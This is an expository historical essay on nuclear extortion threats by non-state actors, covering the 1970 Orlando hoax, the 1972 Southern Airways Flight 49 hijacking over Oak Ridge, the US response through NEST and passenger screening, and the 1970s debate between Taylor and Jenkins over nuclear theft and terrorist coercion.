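# Nuclear extortion threats by non-state actors and how governments respond

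## What a nuclear extortion threat is and what it forces a government to decide

A nuclear extortion threat is a message in which someone demands something, usually money or a political act, and threatens nuclear or radiological harm if the recipient refuses. Most have come from private persons acting alone or in small groups. An early American case was a 1970 threat against Orlando, Florida. Others followed often enough that the United States built a standing system to deal with them. Nearly all were bluffs. The federal Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) drew scientists and technicians from the nuclear weapons laboratories to look for hidden devices. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, counts more than 100 threats and incidents that NEST evaluated in those years, and only a dozen for which it deployed.

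Every nuclear extortion threat raises the same questions: whether it is real, where the device is, who is in charge, and whether the government should concede anything. Officials rarely have time to answer them in order before the deadline in the letter.

An empty threat requires neither a search nor a concession, so the government starts with a credibility assessment, a structured judgement of whether the author has the will, technical knowledge and practical means to carry out the threat. That judgement is seldom certain, and a search may have to begin before the analysts have finished. The search is much harder if the letter names only a city than if it names particular sites. In November 1975 someone signing as "Fision" told the president of Union Oil of California that a 20-kiloton device (one with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT) was hidden on company property around Los Angeles, which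 gave NEST particular sites to search. It found no device, and the author went to prison.

It is hard to decide who should be in charge because no single agency has all the necessary skills. Detectives look for whoever made the threat, physicists look for the device, specialists may have to disable it, and a mayor may have to decide whether to evacuate. In the United States, the FBI is the lead agency for domestic incidents, which means it directs the others. The State Department leads for incidents abroad, under a 1982 memorandum it signed with the Departments of Energy and Defense.

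Conceding does not necessarily end the threat. The extortionist has a reason to keep the weapon, since giving it up means losing leverage, and can then use it to make another demand. This enforcement problem leaves the victim little reason to pay the first time. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, recognized it early. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he doubted that terrorists could permanently change a nation's policy with a bomb, since they would have to keep up the threat without being discovered or betrayed. A cash ransom is easier to imagine because payment is a single act, although somebody still has to collect it. Jenkins also thought that one successful scheme would inspire imitators, so a government deciding whether to pay has to consider future threats as well as the current one.

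### How extortion differs from an unannounced attack

An extortionist has to send a message, which an attacker who only wants to destroy a city has no reason to do. The message gives the government some time, a text to study, perhaps a channel for replying, and often a place where the extortionist expects to pick up money. When an extortionist wrote to the manager of a nuclear fuel plant in 1979, NEST had Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, analyse the wording for clues about the writer. An extortionist with a real device also has a motive to keep it from going off while bargaining continues. A government facing an unannounced attack has to rely on guarding nuclear material, on intelligence about who might be seeking it, and on detectors at borders and elsewhere.

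The distinction between the two is not always clear. An extortionist whose demand fails may carry out the threat, and a group that obtained a bomb might prefer to hold it in reserve. Osama bin Laden claimed in a 1999 interview that al-Qaeda had nuclear and chemical weapons and would use them in retaliation for similar attacks on Muslims. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites this claim in discussing whether terrorists might use a bomb for deterrence, but notes that such a weapon would probably provoke a worldwide effort to find and eliminate it. Possession without a specific demand is still coercive, but it gives the police much less to investigate than a ransom note does.

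### What an extortionist can threaten

The most powerful weapon an extortionist could claim to hold is a nuclear weapon stolen from a state's arsenal. Thieves would have to get past the guards, move the weapon without being caught and then make it work. The last step is an obstacle because the United States put locking devices on its nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to reduce the risk of unauthorised use. If the thieves succeeded, the weapon could do as much harm as a military strike. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and many later weapons are much larger.

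An improvised nuclear device is a crude bomb, built outside a state weapons programme, that is meant to produce a nuclear explosion. Its makers would need suitable nuclear material, several kinds of technical skill, and time to work unobserved. Jenkins put the probable yield in the tenths of a kiloton, equivalent to several hundred tons of conventional explosive. That is far less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but thousands of times that of the largest bomb terrorists had set off by 1977. His figure is an old estimate for a weapon that nobody is known to have built, and he stressed that even the builders could not be sure how it would perform.

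A radiological dispersal device, often called a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It is much easier to make than a nuclear bomb, because many kinds of radioactive material would work and some are kept in ordinary civilian premises. By the time Jenkins wrote, burglars had taken such material from American hospitals and research facilities, and a man with a history of mental illness had contaminated several railway coaches in Austria. Jenkins expected a deliberate release to cause some immediate deaths, a larger number of delayed illnesses and eventually a statistical rise in cancer. The harm would vary enormously with the material and the place, and in many cases the main effects would probably be fear, closed streets and cleanup.

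An attack on a reactor needs no bomb material, only access to the site and the ability to damage it. A reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, but damage to its core can release radioactive material. Jenkins thought saboteurs could probably disable a reactor but considered it unsettled whether they could cause a significant release. The harm could therefore range from a costly shutdown to the contamination of a wide area. By 1977, terrorists in Argentina had briefly seized a reactor still under construction, saboteurs had done expensive damage at a nuclear site in France, and someone had planted a 40-pound bomb beside a reactor in Sweden. The practical difference for the government is that it already knows where the target is.

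### Why the material is the main obstacle to a bomb

A nuclear explosion comes from a chain reaction. An atom of uranium-235 or plutonium splits and releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and the reaction has to multiply extremely fast, before its energy blows the material apart. Natural uranium will not do this because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, takes specialised industrial plant. Plutonium comes from reactors and must be separated chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. States have done both at great expense. A private group would in practice have to steal the finished material or buy it from someone who had, which is why Jenkins called acquisition the principal impediment.

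No practical quantity of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, will make a bomb. It contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and generally only a few per cent. It works in a reactor because water or another substance slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. But a reaction that depends on slowed neutrons is far too slow for a bomb. Without the slowing, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons, or takes too much of their energy, for the reaction to grow explosively.

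The US legal term "special nuclear material" covers plutonium and enriched uranium, including uranium that is useless for weapons, so a threat can involve real special nuclear material without any risk of a nuclear explosion. In 1979, an employee of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, who had removed some low-enriched uranium, sent a letter threatening to send vials of it to activist groups and news outlets unless he received money. Richelson recounts that NEST deployed. The stolen uranium could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

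Experts disagree about how hard it would be for a group that already had weapons-grade material to build a bomb. Jenkins reported that one former weapons designer thought a single person might conceivably build a crude one, another expert preferred three or four people, and a scientist insisted on at least six with very different specialities. The National Academies report that repeated government studies have found it plausible for a sophisticated terrorist group to succeed, with highly enriched uranium the more straightforward route. Sceptics answer that written knowledge is not enough because bomb-making depends on experience that terrorists will not have. However, states have nearly always succeeded in their first nuclear test without experienced staff. That comparison seems to overstate terrorists' chances somewhat, because a state can run a project for years without worrying about a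 police raid.

Nuclear material is also less secure than it looked in the 1970s. Jenkins said in 1977 that there was no evidence of any criminal or terrorist group trying to acquire it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thieves took kilogram quantities of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium in several well-documented cases, and both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear weapons. The material is still hard to obtain, but an analyst can no longer dismiss a threat by saying that nobody has ever tried.

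### Why a bluff is cheap to send and costly to ignore

A bluffer needs little more than a written threat. Jenkins pointed out that a well-publicised hoax could alarm people as much as a real weapon if they had no way of knowing it was a hoax, and that the word "nuclear" itself causes much of the alarm. Responding is expensive for the government. By 1996, NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to a site.

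Officials cannot ignore a threat letter just because it is probably a hoax. Leaving other considerations aside, a response is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *r* is the chance that a response prevents the loss, *L* is the loss if the device goes off, and *C* is the cost of responding. Suppose, for illustration, that a search costs $1 million, the explosion would cost $10 billion, and the searchers have a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. On these numbers, the search is worth its cost if the probability of a real device exceeds one in a thousand, so an official who is 99 per cent sure that the letter is a hoax should still send the team.

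This calculation leaves out the harm that searching can do. A visible search can frighten people into fleeing the city dangerously, and news of it may encourage more threats. A team that responds to every hoax will be tired or in the wrong place when a threat is real. A government can reduce these risks by making a small effort to assess the message before it commits to a large search. The United States seems to have done roughly this. The initial assessment often ended the matter, and the largest actual NEST deployment up to 1996 involved 45 people. However, a wrong initial assessment could leave a real device in place.

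### What officials feared before 1970

The US government worried about hidden nuclear bombs long before private individuals began sending extortion letters, but it suspected other governments. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, told a congressional hearing in 1946 that it was feasible to smuggle the components of a bomb into a city like New York and detonate it there. The Atomic Energy Commission, then responsible for nuclear weapons, commissioned a study of whether anyone could detect such smuggling. In *Intelligence Estimates of Nuclear Terrorism*, a review of declassified assessments, Zenko (2006) found that American officials had regularly worried about clandestine nuclear attack since the weapons first existed.

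In August 1951, analysts working on national intelligence estimates, the formal joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies, considered whether Soviet agents might bring in nuclear weapons by disguised aircraft, merchant ship, commercial cargo or diplomatic channels. According to *Like the commies before them*, in Maclean's, they also considered submarine landings, entry through Mexico and American sympathisers who would help to assemble the parts. Diplomats caused particular concern because customs officers could not freely search their baggage. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2012), a project named SCREWDRIVER (1950–52) led to DOORSTOP (1953–70), which aimed to detect Soviet bloc diplomats smuggling in nuclear material. From 1953, an interdepartmental committee with members from Customs, the FBI, the military and the Atomic Energy Commission studied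 countermeasures.

By 1960 the analysts were less worried about a clandestine Soviet attack. They accepted that the Soviet Union could carry one out but thought it very unlikely unless Moscow had already decided to start a general war. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, reopened the question. In January 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a new assessment, complaining in *Clandestine Introduction of Nuclear Weapons to the United States* (1968) that the existing work, from 1963, did not deal with the Chinese nuclear threat.

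The resulting estimate, the CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Weapons of Mass Destruction into the US* (1968), comes closest to extortion. China had no other means of striking the United States with nuclear weapons, so the analysts asked whether it might hide one on American soil to deter an American attack. They judged this unlikely because Beijing could not be sure the deterrent would work, and discovery might bring a devastating American strike. They applied similar reasoning to the Soviet Union, which by hiding weapons would risk losing surprise and provoking the United States into attacking first. The CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Nuclear Weapons into the US* (July 1970) added the possibility that China might plant a bomb disguised as a Soviet one to set off a crisis or war between the superpowers.

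This reassurance depended on the suspect being a government with a country to lose. The anonymous author of a letter has no capital city to retaliate against, may not be rational in the way the analysts assumed the Soviet and Chinese governments were, and risks very little if the threat is false. The government had some warning that the threat was changing. In 1967 a panel advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended safeguards against terrorists or criminals acquiring nuclear weapons or material, and the commission responded with its first rules requiring private owners of nuclear material to protect it. Those rules addressed theft, but a police chief who received a threatening letter still had no way to tell whether its author had a bomb, and no trained team to call if the threat might be real.

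## The Orlando bomb threat of 1970 and the hijacking of Southern Airways Flight 49 in 1972

In October 1970, the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found an extortion note on his windshield, typed in red. The writer claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" containing uranium-235 in the city, and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. Cameron Reed, writing up Michael Larson's 2012 talk to the American Physical Society, describes the science in the note as garbled. A second, handwritten note followed, with a drawing of the supposed device and a return address.

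An expert who looked at the drawing thought it roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for such a case, and the police had to take the threat seriously. The return address led them to an abandoned house, where neighbours said a boy occasionally mowed the lawn. His handwriting matched the second note. He was 14 and, according to the technology site Gizmodo, had no access to nuclear material.

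*Who you gonna call?* (Oman, 2014), a history thesis that relies here on Richelson's book about NEST, gives a different version. In this account, the letter went to the police department, the weapon was a hydrogen bomb and the ransom was $1 million. The police were sceptical, so they asked for proof through the channel described in the letter and received the drawing. The expert, an armament officer from a nearby Air Force base, said the design appeared workable. The police then left the money at a vacant house. Their investigation eventually led to the boy, who confessed, and a judge put him under the supervision of two scientists in the hope that he would put his talents to better use.

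Both accounts date from more than forty years after the event. Some of their differences are easy to reconcile. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a muddled letter could have mentioned both. The vacant house is presumably the one in the return address. It matters more whether the police left the money. If they did, the first threat on Richelson's list led them to leave a ransom for a teenager who had only a drawing.

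The drawing was evidence that its author had read about bombs, but not that he had any material to build one. An armament officer knows military weapons, but that does not necessarily qualify them to judge a home-made design. It would have been more useful to know whether any suitable uranium was missing, but neither Reed nor Oman records anyone answering that question. Investigators solved the case through ordinary detective work, helped by the address the extortionist had given.

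### The hijackers and their demands

Two years later, three men threatened the government's nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from a hijacked airliner. Hijacking was familiar by then. MPR News' *Book documents 'golden era' of skyjacking* (2013) gives a total of 159 commercial flights hijacked in the United States between 1961 and 1972. The journalist Brendan Koerner, who wrote a history of the period, says the airlines considered hijacking a manageable risk. They expected that if they complied, the passengers would be safe, the aircraft would be returned and the police would probably recover any ransom. They also thought that complying occasionally would cost less than searching passengers at every airport.

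The leader, 27-year-old Louis Moore, had sued the city of Detroit for police brutality in November 1971. In October 1972 the police arrested him and a friend, Henry Jackson, for sexual assault, and both men said the charge was retaliation for the lawsuit. They posted bail and fled with Moore's half-brother, Melvin Cale, a burglar who had escaped from a halfway house. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tennessee Narrowly Dodged Bullet in Tense ’72 Hijack Episode* (2001), Cale had grown up in Knoxville and had once worked in nearby Oak Ridge. This may be why the men thought of Oak Ridge as a target.

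The hijackers hid guns and hand grenades in a raincoat and carried them aboard Southern Airways Flight 49, a DC-9 flying from Memphis to Miami with several stops. The plane left Birmingham, Alabama, after 7:20 on the evening of Friday 10 November, and about ten minutes later the men broke through the cockpit door holding a gun to a flight attendant's head. They demanded $10 million, ten parachutes and ten bulletproof vests. They also wanted a letter from the White House certifying the money as an irrevocable "government grant", apparently believing this would let them keep it.

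The Los Angeles Times reports that Flight 49 had 27 passengers and four crew aboard, while *Southern Airways Flight 49*, an article on the local history site Bhamwiki, puts the number of hostages at 34.

### Thirty hours in the air and on the ground

The hijackers wanted to collect the money in Detroit. The co-pilot, Harold Johnson, recalled in the Shelby County Reporter's *Co-pilot recounts 30-hour airline hijacking* that the crew first landed at Jackson, Mississippi, for fuel. Fog then prevented a landing in Detroit, so they flew to Cleveland and then to Toronto. By this time the hijackers had drunk much of the liquor on board. At Toronto the airline offered them $500,000, which Moore refused. He ordered the plane to Tennessee and radioed the airline that this was its last chance. If the money did not come, he said, "we're going to bomb Oak Ridge".

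By Saturday the DC-9 was circling over the Oak Ridge site. The hijackers had set a deadline of 1 p.m. When it arrived, the pilots told them that the plane had crossed into another time zone and the deadline was still an hour away. The excuse seems to have worked, and the threat to Oak Ridge ended after about an hour, when the airline said it would pay.

The two pilots remembered that hour differently. The captain, William Haas, wrote in his book that the hijackers were furious at the White House's lack of interest and forced him into a steep dive towards Oak Ridge, and that he pulled out only when the airline gave in. Johnson told the Los Angeles Times that the plane never went below 8,000 to 10,000 feet, and that it descended that far only so the hijackers could identify the place. In either case, the plane came close enough to alarm people on the ground. Jim Alexander, then a government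 spokesman at Oak Ridge, remembered seeing the airliner circling high overhead.

Southern Airways was a small company and could not find $10 million. Koerner and the Los Angeles Times agree that it raised about $2 million, though some accounts give figures as high as $2.5 million. The airline gambled that a ransom weighing around 150 pounds would impress the hijackers so much that they would not count it. The plane landed at Chattanooga to collect the money, and the plan worked. The men were delighted and handed out wads of cash, including $300,000 to the captain and co-pilot.

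The hijackers had promised to release the passengers at Chattanooga, but kept them after receiving the money. This is a fairly clear example of the enforcement problem. The payment got the hijackers to leave Oak Ridge, but it could not make them release the hostages, whom they still needed as protection against the police. The airline also cheated by paying only a fifth of the ransom demanded, and could do so only because the hijackers did not check the amount.

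The hijackers then ordered the crew to fly to Havana, where Fidel Castro came to the airport and negotiated with them while they stayed on board. In Koerner's account, the Cubans would not let them off the plane, whereas Ultimate70s' *Sunday November 12, 1972*, a digest of the weekend's news, reports that they rejected Castro's offer. They took off and landed near Orlando to refuel, where FBI agents surrounded the plane and shot out its tyres.

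The shooting nearly caused the deaths that the ransom was meant to prevent. The hijackers fired back, and one of them dragged Johnson into the cabin and told him to stand up so the passengers could watch him die. Johnson dived to the floor and a bullet hit his right arm. Another hijacker helped him back to the cockpit, and Haas took off on the damaged wheels. He landed safely in Havana, where Cuban soldiers arrested the three men and impounded the money to return it to the airline.

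Ultimate70s gives the duration as 29 hours and 12 minutes, with nine landings. The hijacking would then have ended shortly after midnight on Sunday 12 November, which matches the date in the Los Angeles Times, although the newspaper calls it a 32-hour ordeal. The digest puts the first landing in Havana on Friday night, which cannot be right because the plane was still over Tennessee at lunchtime on Saturday.

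### What a crash at Oak Ridge could have done

Accounts disagree on the target. The Los Angeles Times says the hijackers meant a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which other accounts identify as the High Flux Isotope Reactor. In an interview with Notre Dame Magazine, the historian John Wigger names the uranium enrichment plant instead. Oak Ridge also had the Y-12 plant, which made parts for nuclear weapons. Moore's radio message mentioned only Oak Ridge, and the hijackers quite possibly did not have the same building in mind the whole time.

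A crash into the reactor was a more frightening possibility than a crash into the enrichment plant, because a reactor that has been running contains the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. An enrichment plant contains a great deal of uranium, but uranium that has not been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, and much of the harm from a crash there would have come from toxic chemicals.

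Koerner points out that the reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, a material used in many bombs. However, a crash could not have turned the reactor into a bomb. An impact that scattered the fuel or drained the water around it would have tended to stop the chain reaction. The realistic danger was that the impact or a fire would break open the fuel. The reactor produced roughly 100 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a large power reactor, so it had much less radioactive material to release. The steel vessel and pool of water around the core would also have given it some protection.

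Alexander told the Los Angeles Times that the best guess at the site had been that a crash would demolish the building and release radioactivity, but that the contamination would more than likely stay on government land. That seems reasonable for a reactor of this size, but Alexander had been the site's spokesman and was recalling the guess 29 years later. Wind or a fuel fire could also have carried some material further. Serious contamination of Knoxville seems to have been possible but unlikely, though the people in the building and on the aircraft would probably have died.

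A crash into the reactor was far from certain. The hijackers had little training, according to the Los Angeles Times, and presumably needed one of the pilots to fly the plane into a particular building. Johnson said he had no doubt that they would have dived into Oak Ridge if the money had not come. Haas's widow said her husband might have let the hijackers believe he would do it, but never would have. If the hijackers had killed the pilots, the plane would have come down more or less at random. They would also have had to be willing to die, but they asked for parachutes and a letter protecting their money, so they probably hoped to live and spend it. This would have been little comfort to officials at the time, who had about an hour and faced hijackers who were drunk, armed and angry.

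It is unclear how much the staff at Oak Ridge did to protect the reactor. The Los Angeles Times says that "reports suggest" an evacuation, but Alexander could not confirm it, and an evacuation would have protected only the staff. Neither the newspaper nor Koerner mentions a shutdown. Shutting down the reactor would have been sensible because it stops the chain reaction and cuts the heat to a few per cent of normal within minutes, making the fuel less likely to melt if the cooling fails. The radioactive material already in the core would have remained there.

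### Passenger screening and the agreement with Cuba

Airports across the United States started screening every passenger on 5 January 1973, eight weeks after the hijacking began. CFR Education, a teaching site run by the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Federal Aviation Administration was reacting to the realisation that a hijacking could kill many people. Koerner also calls the screening a direct response to Flight 49. The timing supports them, but the hijacking was probably the last of several causes. Wigger told Notre Dame Magazine that hijackings had become more violent in 1972 and that a few passengers had died. Some airlines were already checking selected passengers, and the new rule extended the checks to everyone.

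The hijacking of Flight 49 discredited the airlines' reasons for resisting such a rule. They had assumed that a hijacker could endanger only one aircraft and the people on it, and that meeting the hijacker's demands would get those people home. But the hijackers threatened people on the ground at Oak Ridge, and at Chattanooga they took the money without releasing anyone.

The second consequence was diplomatic. Hijackers had been going to Cuba for years, partly because the United States had no agreement with Castro's government on sending them back. Some time before Flight 49, Kissinger reminded President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Nixon had already authorised an offer for the two countries to return each other's hijackers. Cuba had replied that it was willing to work something out, but Secretary of State William Rogers was not very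 hopeful and suspected that the Cubans were only leaving the next move to the United States.

The earlier talks had failed over Cuban exiles. Vallimarescu (1973) explained in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff* that Cuba wanted any agreement to cover people who had left the island illegally, including those already in the United States, and to prohibit émigré raids on Cuba. Cuba announced that it was ready to negotiate after several hijackings by men who were plainly criminals. Vallimarescu wrote of "incidents" in the plural, so Flight 49 was not the only one that mattered. But Nixon clearly had it in mind, since the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists Southern Airways among the subjects when he and Rogers discussed the agreement by telephone on 13 February 1973.

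The negotiations moved quickly. In Hurwitch's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder*, approved on 17 November 1972, Rogers asks the Swiss, who represented American interests in Havana, to carry a message there as soon as possible, and insists that policy towards Cuba is otherwise unchanged. Cuban and Swiss officials met on 25 November, and the Cubans brought a draft. On 20 December a Cuban vice-minister told the Swiss ambassador that the remaining differences did not look insurmountable, according to Meyer's *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*. The United States and Cuba concluded the agreement on 15 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement* (1974).

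The United States and Cuba each agreed either to return a hijacker for trial or to try him under whichever of its own laws carried the most severe penalty. Each also had to send back the passengers, the aircraft and any extorted money, as Cuba had already set out to do with the Southern Airways ransom. Either government could show leniency to someone fleeing political persecution and in imminent danger of death, but only if he had hurt nobody and demanded no money. The United States also promised to punish people who prepared attacks on Cuban ships and aircraft from American soil. The agreement applied only to future acts, which protected the exiles already in the United States.

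This also meant it did not cover the Flight 49 hijackers. They spent eight years in Cuban prisons and returned to the United States in 1980, where a court in Birmingham sentenced them to 20 to 25 years. Moore served seven years of his sentence.

*Plane hijackings between Cuba and the United States*, a history of the negotiations, credits the agreement with significantly reducing hijackings. The agreement probably helped, but universal screening had begun only six weeks earlier, so their effects are hard to separate. The agreement was meant to last five years, but Castro denounced it in October 1976 after blaming American agencies for the crash of a Cuban airliner. The State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* (1976) denied any involvement and called his decision "unjustified and arbitrary". The agreement expired on 15 April 1977.

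### Why the official responses differed

The Orlando boy claimed to have a bomb that could destroy a city, but he had no bomb. The police had to find out whether there was any danger, and they had time to exchange messages and talk to the neighbours. The Flight 49 hijackers had no nuclear device either, but everyone could see the aircraft over Oak Ridge, and the people on board were clearly in danger. Officials had to guess whether the hijackers would really dive into the reactor and what would happen to it if they did, and they could not have settled either question before the deadline.

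This helps to explain why Flight 49 changed official policy so much faster. Its hijackers had to carry guns and grenades past an airport gate, and the government could stop others from doing the same by ordering airlines to search passengers. The rule worked against any armed hijacker, whatever he intended to threaten, so nobody had to decide how likely another attack on a reactor was. There was no equivalent measure against threatening letters, which even a boy without uranium could still send.

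The Orlando threat alone did not lead the government to create a search team or a system for judging threats, perhaps because the police had solved the case without them. More hoaxes in the early 1970s prompted Fred Jessen of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the weapons laboratories, to begin work on a response. The government still had no national search team during the Flight 49 hijacking in November 1972, although one would have been of little use at Oak Ridge, where nothing was hidden. Orlando had exposed the lack of both a search team and a system for judging threats, and the government still had neither when an extortionist threatened Boston in May 1974.

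## The 1970s alarm over nuclear theft and the argument about terrorist coercion

In the Orlando case, nobody seems to have checked whether any uranium was missing. By 1974, many physicists, lawyers and officials were worried about missing material. They feared that criminals or terrorists would steal plutonium, which the nuclear industry wanted to start using as a commercial fuel, and build a bomb. Brian Jenkins of RAND agreed that this was possible but doubted that terrorists would gain much by it.

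### The case for alarm

An early scare came in 1965, when a fuel plant in Pennsylvania could not account for more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium. Blair and Brewer note in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (1977) that investigators found no evidence of theft and thought the uranium had probably gone out with the scrap. The loss still led the Atomic Energy Commission to set up an office for safeguards, the industry's term for measures to prevent theft and recover stolen material.

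The best-known warning came from Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed fission bombs at Los Alamos, and Mason Willrich, a law professor. Their book *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974) examined the civilian fuel cycle, the chain of plants that make reactor fuel and deal with it after use. In *The Plutonium Decision* (1974), Speth, Tamplin and Cochran quote Taylor and Willrich's view that the chances of theft were minimal while the plutonium remained in spent fuel, where intense radiation protects it. The danger began once a reprocessing plant had separated the plutonium, and continued while companies stored it, shipped it and made it into new fuel.

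Willrich and Taylor estimated that such material would be worth $3,000 to $15,000 a kilogram as fuel, roughly the price of black-market heroin, and perhaps hundreds of times more to a group that wanted a weapon. They also thought that a few people, conceivably even one person alone, could build a crude bomb within several weeks if they had the plutonium and explosives. A one-kiloton explosion could destroy several large office buildings, and a low-yield bomb in a crowded district might kill tens of thousands of people.

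Taylor's experience made him hard to dismiss, but it may also have led him to underestimate how hard the work would be for a beginner. He could not publish the classified knowledge behind his judgement. John McPhee brought Taylor's views to a much wider audience in his book-length profile, *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). McPhee accompanied Taylor to nuclear plants and to the World Trade Center, where Taylor considered what a small bomb could do to the towers. In McPhee's account, Taylor thought that the essential physics was already public and that the material was badly guarded.

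The Atomic Energy Commission's own consultants gave it much the same warning. In April 1974 a group led by David Rosenbaum reported that the problem had "changed rapidly for the worse" because terrorists had better skills, intelligence, weapons and finances. The group considered an illicit bomb a greater potential danger to the public than a power plant accident, yet the rules to prevent a bomb were much less strict. The Rosenbaum report was about as pessimistic as Taylor about bomb-making, and treated getting the material as the only substantial obstacle left.

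Speth and his co-authors worked for an environmental group that opposed plutonium fuel, so they had reason to quote the most worrying passages. But the commission conceded in a draft assessment of August 1974 that its current measures would not keep the risk of theft small enough. Speth and his co-authors also cite projections of 140 tons of plutonium recovered from commercial reactors by 1985 and 1,700 tons by 2000. A 0.1 percent accounting error in 140 tons would be about 140 kilograms, enough for many bombs, and a thief who took less might escape notice.

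President Nixon was worried too. On 27 April 1974, after Nixon had received a report on the protection of nuclear material in the United States, Henry Kissinger signed National Security Decision Memorandum 254 on his behalf. According to Richelson, it recorded Nixon's special concern with sabotage, plutonium contamination and armed attacks by terrorists. Someone could damage a reactor or contaminate a city with stolen plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. The memorandum was an instruction to officials, so it shows what Nixon feared, but not how easy he thought theft or bomb-making would be.

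Three weeks later India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped build. In June the White House issued a companion directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (reproduced by the Office of the Historian), about working with other countries as nuclear power spread and weapons-usable material became more available.

Blair and Brewer thought the focus on home-made bombs was too narrow. Officials had largely stopped worrying about the theft or misuse of finished weapons, which were far more destructive. Blair and Brewer wanted a policy that kept terrorists from acquiring any "real or apparent" nuclear capability. An apparent capability matters as much as a real one for extortion, since a group can make demands with a weapon that officials only believe it has.

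### Jenkins on what terrorists wanted

Jenkins accepted that an outsider could probably build a crude bomb, but he questioned whether terrorists would want to use one. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he argued that mass casualties did not serve terrorists' goals and could turn the public against them. He therefore considered a nuclear explosion or the deliberate spreading of radioactive material the least likely threats, and hoaxes and minor incidents at nuclear sites much more likely. His 1977 summary of the argument, "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead," became famous.

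A group seeking publicity and alarm could get both far more easily by seizing a nuclear site or sending a convincing hoax than by building a bomb. Jenkins thought radioactive contamination was especially ill-suited to terrorists because much of the harm would appear years later as cancer, and they could not stop it even after getting what they wanted.

The record up to then fitted this view. Jenkins counted 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975, 240 of them bomb threats. The only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by a fleeing intruder. Terrorists had not even killed as many people as they could have with ordinary explosives. Jenkins acknowledged that this evidence, though fair for the groups of the time, was weak for later ones.

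He also thought that the people most willing to kill at random, disturbed individuals, were the least able to build a bomb. Organised groups had more money and skill, but they also had supporters to lose and members who might betray a plan they found repugnant. This reasoning fails if a disciplined group wants mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had both money and scientists, and al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001. Jenkins's sentence was already less reliable than it had been in 1977 by the time Schmid (1997) listed it among the "truisms" about terrorism in *Terrorism and The Use of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

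Jenkins had foreseen such exceptions. In *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (1979), he wrote that the restraints might fail in groups that held apocalyptic beliefs, saw their enemies as less than human, or faced defeat. Despite his scepticism, he favoured heavy security and caution about plutonium fuel, calling himself a "prudent agnostic". His policy views were therefore closer to Taylor's than their disagreement about terrorists might suggest.

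### How a bomb might be turned into a concession

The 1979 paper contains Jenkins's fullest analysis of nuclear coercion. He wrote it for a colloquium that the CIA and the Defense Department commissioned on the consequences of nuclear proliferation. Its premise is that a serious act of nuclear terrorism has already happened.

He first considered what terrorists could demand. Threatening thousands of lives to free a handful of prisoners seemed disproportionate to him, but a demand large enough to match the threat might be impossible to grant. No government, for example, was likely to agree to abolish itself, even to save a city. He also returned to a difficulty he had raised in 1977, that terrorists would have to sustain the threat to secure a lasting change of policy.

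The last difficulty was enforcing a deal. The government has less reason to yield if the terrorists refuse to surrender the device, but once they surrender it, nothing prevents the government from breaking its promise, particularly a promise to change a policy.

A simple calculation, which is not in Jenkins's paper, shows why a bigger bomb does not solve this. Let *L* be the loss if the device goes off, *q* the chance that it goes off if the government refuses, and *k* the chance if the government concedes. Conceding makes sense only if (*q* − *k*) × *L* exceeds the cost of the concession, including the cost of encouraging imitators. Suppose *L* is $10 billion and *q* is 20 per cent. If the extortionists hand over the device and *k* is zero, conceding reduces the expected loss by $2 billion. If they keep it and *k* is 19 per cent, conceding reduces the expected loss by only $100 million.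 A larger bomb raises both figures, but conceding still removes only a small share of the expected loss unless it makes an explosion much less likely.

Some demands partly avoid the problem. A government cannot easily take back a ransom, or prisoners who have reached a friendly country, so the extortionists could give up the bomb and still keep what they had gained. But these are the small demands that Jenkins thought out of proportion to a nuclear threat. That disproportion seems to me mainly a difficulty for the terrorists, who would have put a great deal into the threat and gained rather little. Releasing a few prisoners would be a small concession for a government that believed a city was at stake.

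Jenkins appears to have seen this, because he suggested that a group might make such a demand where governments had refused to yield over ordinary hostages. It might also ask for a multimillion-dollar ransom to recover its costs, and for political leaders to make humiliating speeches on television. His argument therefore applies much better to sweeping political demands than to demands for money or prisoners.

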